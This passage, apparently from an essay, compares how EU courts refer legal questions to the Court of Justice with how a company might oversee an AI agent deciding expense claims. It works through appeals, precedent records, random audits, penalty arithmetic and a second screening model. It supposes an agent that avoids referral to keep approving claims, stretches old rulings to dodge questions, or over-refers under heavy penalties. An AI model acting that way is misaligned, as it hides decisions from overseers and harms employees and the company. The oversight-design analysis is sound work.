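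Nearly all complaints fail on either estimate, but many may have deserved to, so the success rate cannot show how many wrongful refusals the court overlooks. One documented example is *Gondert*, where the Constitutional Court had refused to admit the lawyer's complaint without giving reasons.

A company could let employees appeal an agent's decisions to the policy owner. This would catch mistakes that hurt the employee, such as wrongly refused taxi claims. But employees have no reason to appeal wrongly approved claims, so an agent rewarded for approvals could avoid referral for years without a complaint. If every appeal counted against the agent, it might also approve or escalate whatever an employee seemed likely to contest.

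### Filtering needless questions

The Court of Justice has two main filters against overuse. It can declare a reference inadmissible if the question is hypothetical, has no connection with the dispute or comes without the facts needed to answer it. It can also deal with an easy question by simple order.

Both filters save the Court of Justice work, but they apply only after the national court has suspended its case. A court that wants delay therefore still gets some, and one that wants cover for an easy but unpopular decision can use an order just as it would use a judgment. Inadmissibility is a stronger deterrent because it can embarrass the judge. However, judges have told researchers that they already feared for their reputations if they referred, and a public rejection may deter unsure judges more than strategic ones.

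In October 2024 the EU also began to divide references between the Court of Justice and the General Court. The General Court now answers most references on value added tax, excise duties, customs, tariff classification, passenger compensation and emissions trading. The Court of Justice still receives every reference first and keeps those that raise wider questions, such as those about fundamental rights. About a tenth of all new references went to the General Court in 2025.

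This adds capacity without discouraging anyone from asking, and it can shorten the wait considerably. In the earlier queue, a policy owner who could answer 10 questions a day received 9.5, and each answer took two days on average. If a colleague took over a tenth of these questions, the policy owner would receive 8.55 a day and the average would fall to about 0.7 days. Shorter waits make both honest and needless questions easier to ask, so some of the gain may disappear as people ask more.

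The most useful filter for an agent would be a searchable record of the policy owner's past answers, which the agent must check before asking. Each entry should include the facts, the reasons, the date and the version of the policy. If the policy owner has already ruled on a taxi ride where the alternative was a 70-minute bus ride, the agent can apply that ruling to the next similar case.

The main risk is that the agent stretches an old answer to avoid asking a new question. For example, a ruling on a 70-minute journey does not settle a 35-minute one. Under the distinction in *Remling*, the agent could simply cite a ruling on materially identical facts, but would have to explain why a ruling on different facts still applied. The record should also mark approvals that a tired reviewer gave with one click, so that the agent does not treat them as rulings.

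### Auditing the decisions an agent keeps

None of these safeguards works well if nobody notices that there was a question. An auditor can find such cases by randomly sampling decisions the agent made alone, including those it described as routine. Such an audit could have found the mistake behind the Norwegian convictions, provided the auditor knew the European rules.

Suppose that keeping a decision is worth 1 to the agent and that the company audits 5% of kept decisions. If the penalty for keeping a decision it should have referred is F, the agent's expected loss is 0.05 × F, which exceeds the gain of 1 only if F is above 20. If auditors overlook half of the wrongly kept decisions they examine, the penalty must be above 40. If they examine 20% of kept decisions and overlook nothing, a penalty above 5 is enough.

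For an AI agent, a penalty is a deduction from a score. It can influence the agent only if developers use that score in training or to choose between models and instructions. An agent that is already deployed and never receives the results will behave as before, but the company can still use the audit to restrict what the agent may decide.

A very high penalty can lead an agent to refer too many questions, because the agent can't always predict what an auditor will think of a borderline decision. Let F be the penalty and v the chance that an auditor would say the agent should have referred the question. If the company audits only kept decisions, keeping one is worth 1 − 0.05 × F × v to the agent and referring it is worth 0, so the agent keeps the decision only if v is below 20/F. With a penalty of 200, it refers every question on which it sees more than a 10% chance of criticism.

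If the company also audits 5% of referrals and deducts F for each needless one, referring is worth −0.05 × F × (1 − v). The agent then keeps the decision if v is below 1/2 + 10/F.

| Penalty | Keeps the decision if v is below (only kept decisions audited) | Keeps the decision if v is below (both audited) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 80% | 90% |
| 50 | 40% | 70% |
| 200 | 10% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 51% |

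If the company audits only kept decisions, a higher penalty pushes the agent towards referring almost everything. If it audits referrals too, a higher penalty moves the agent towards referring the questions that an auditor would more likely than not want referred. With a low penalty, the agent keeps too many decisions under either system because it gains 1 from each one it keeps. The company can correct this by raising the penalty or no longer rewarding the agent for keeping decisions.

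Auditors also need a single standard for both kinds of misuse, and they can use the cost threshold. If a wrong decision is four times as bad as a referral, keeping a decision was unjustified when the agent had less than a 75% chance of being right, and referring it was needless when the chance was higher. DiSorbo and Ju scored their models this way, using accuracy figures from their datasets.

A company would have to estimate this accuracy itself. It could group similar claims, take a sample from each group and have the policy owner decide them without seeing the agent's answers. If the policy owner agrees with the agent on only 60% of claims for taxis taken late when a slow bus was running, the agent should refer such claims, but it should decide ordinary train tickets itself if they agree on 98% of those. Auditors should not penalise a decision merely because it was wrong, since an agent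 that is right 90% of the time and properly decides alone will still make one mistake in ten.

Small audits measure rare errors poorly. If an agent keeps 1,000 decisions and 2% are unjustified, there is about a 36% chance that an audit of 50 finds none of them. The company could examine more of the expensive or unusual claims, as long as it still selects some at random so that the agent cannot predict which. Audits also take reviewers' time, so a high audit rate can bring back the queue the company wanted to avoid.

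### Letting someone else decide what to refer

The safeguards described so far let the interpreter choose whether to refer a question and try to influence that choice. A company or legislator could instead give the choice to someone with no stake in keeping the decision.

EU law mostly doesn't let parties force a reference, because only the national court can make one. Hilpold suggests considering stronger, unfiltered access to the Court of Justice, at least in fundamental rights cases. A general right to force a reference would probably cause severe overuse. In Nilsson's data, which cover nine years, Swedish courts refused 642 of 673 party requests. If the parties had been able to insist, Sweden would have made roughly 700 references instead of 60, and litigants would have asked more often.

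German courts have debated whether a party may challenge a judge's decision to refer. Spieker sees some sense in allowing this, since a higher court could stop a reference based on an obvious mistake. But a higher court could also use the power to shield its own case law from the EU Court of Justice. In *Cartesio* (2008), the Court of Justice held that a higher court may not set aside a reference or order the lower court to resume the case while the reference is pending. Several German appeal courts have rejected such challenges, while Germany's Federal Court of Justice has left the question open.

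A company has more freedom, because an agent has no judicial independence to protect. It could have a second AI model decide which claims go to the policy owner. That model should see the receipt and the timetable, since the first agent's summary might leave out the bus. It should also differ from the first model, or it may overlook the same questions. Audits of the second model should check for both missed and unnecessary referrals, because a screener penalized only for missed questions will send the policy owner nearly everything.

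A fixed rule is simpler and gives the agent no score to protect. The company could require the agent to refer every taxi claim that depends on "reasonably available" until the policy owner has decided ten of them and given reasons. After that, the agent would refer only claims that differ from the recorded ones, and the software would send a random one in twenty of the rest to the policy owner. The rule covers only doubts that somebody has foreseen, and the agent will refer some easy claims at the start. But until those ten rulings were on record, the 48-euro taxi claim would go to the policy owner even if the agent expected a refusal.
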